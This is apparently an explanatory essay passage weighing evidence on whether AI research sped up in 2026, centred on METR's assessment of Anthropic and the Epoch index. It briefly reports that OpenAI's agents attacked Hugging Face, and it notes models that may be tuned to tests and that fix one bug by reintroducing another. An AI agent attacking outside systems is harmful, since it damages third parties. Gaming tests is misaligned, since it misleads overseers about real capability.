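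In a talk published in *Import AI 458* in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that looking at a graph of the Epoch index gave him "a sense of vertigo". He had gone on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. He had tried the model while on leave and knew it was good, but he hadn't realised how much it had changed the company. Some colleagues no longer wrote any code and instead spent their time managing the model and checking its work.

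Clark's leave makes him a useful witness, because he could compare the company before and after without having seen the months in between. He was surprised by what a whole company had done with the model, rather than by the model's improvement, since he already had it at home. The best public score was rising steadily that winter, which fits the earlier argument that a machine can improve at a constant rate and still take over a job quickly once it is good enough.

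He also said in his talk that he used AI to check for typos in the summer of 2023. By 2026 he could ask for 20 graphs of AI progress and receive them after the system had read a few hundred papers, work he thought would have taken him weeks. These dated examples are the recollections of one unusually keen user, but they are more informative than his general statement that the growth rate is increasing. On Epoch's index of public models, the growth rate had increased once, two years earlier.

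The warnings became stronger over the summer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Elon Musk joined Altman in declaring that "We are in the Singularity". That month, employees of AI companies published a letter on pacing the technology. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called progress "drastically faster" and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The letter and Amodei's appeal concern both how fast AI is moving and how fast it should move. Someone could support both because they think safety work is too slow, even if AI had kept exactly to its trend.

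### The case that nothing had sped up

Other well-informed people saw no acceleration. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Like Quinnipiac's poll question, this compares the pace with a forecast, so his remark depends as much on his expectations as on the agents' progress. An executive who had expected 30 points a year on Epoch's index would find 15 disappointing, although it is nearly twice the rate before 2024.

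Marcus and the technology writer Ramez Naam argued instead that progress was following its existing trend. In September 2026 Naam asked where the promised intelligence explosion was. The public data supported them, since the Epoch line had stayed nearly straight for two years. It should have bent upwards if AI had begun to speed up its own development substantially and the companies had released the results promptly.

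Anthropic's public account was also cautious. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public version could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a much smaller speedup.

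### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the dispute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

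The baseline for this comparison begins around the time Epoch's index sped up, so METR was describing a second acceleration, on top of the one that came with reasoning models.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the AECI. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

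The figure could mislead in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

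Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

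The findings made the company's August position look too cautious. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed by the time of the assessment.

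### Why the accounts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

| Claim | What it describes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 14 points a year (Epoch AI) | Best public model from any company | The trend since September 2024 |
| 1.9 times as fast (METR) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Anthropic's rate before October 2025 |
| 1.4 times as fast (METR) | Models from all developers | The rate before October 2025 |
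| Slower than expected (Zuckerberg) | AI agents | His own forecast |

In November, many people favoured access to unreleased models as the explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its staff were getting used to systems outsiders had never seen.

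A company could hide a doubling in its rate of progress from outsiders by waiting longer to release its models. If its internal score rose by 15 points a year and it released each model after two months, the public score would also rise by 15 points a year. If internal progress then doubled to 30 points a year, the public score could keep rising by 15 points a year for another year, as long as the delay gradually grew from two months to seven.

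But judging by the published numbers, access explains only part of the gap. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Including other companies' models made a bigger difference, lowering the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. So Naam and Marcus could be right about the industry's public models while Amodei was right about his own company.

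The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270. Its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes.

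How fast AI seems to improve also depends on the kind of work people do. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and AI developers can use the same check to train a model. Sutskever told Patel he was puzzled that the economic impact lagged so far behind the test results. He described a model that fixes one bug by adding a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. One of his explanations was that researchers design training with the tests in mind. If so, people whose work resembles the tests will see faster progress than people whose work does not, and both groups will describe their own experience accurately.

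Even programmers can misjudge how much AI is helping them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that with the best internal model they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those developers used much weaker tools, so AI may well speed up such work now.

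A twelvefold gain for individuals would also be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes half as long. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument about code. When code takes little effort to write but other parts of research are a bottleneck, engineers may test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often. He offers this as his own view, and others at METR disagree with his model.

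**Financial interest** is harder to assess because it can lead people to overstate or understate the pace of AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the METR report appeared, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. Yet Anthropic's public report in August had, in METR's view, understated the acceleration, and Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Shumer sells AI products, and Zuckerberg runs a company that competes with the leaders. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. These interests are a reason to ask for data, but we can't tell from them who is right.

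METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free in this work and may need its cooperation again. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They changed their minds after seeing data that most people in the public debate have not seen.
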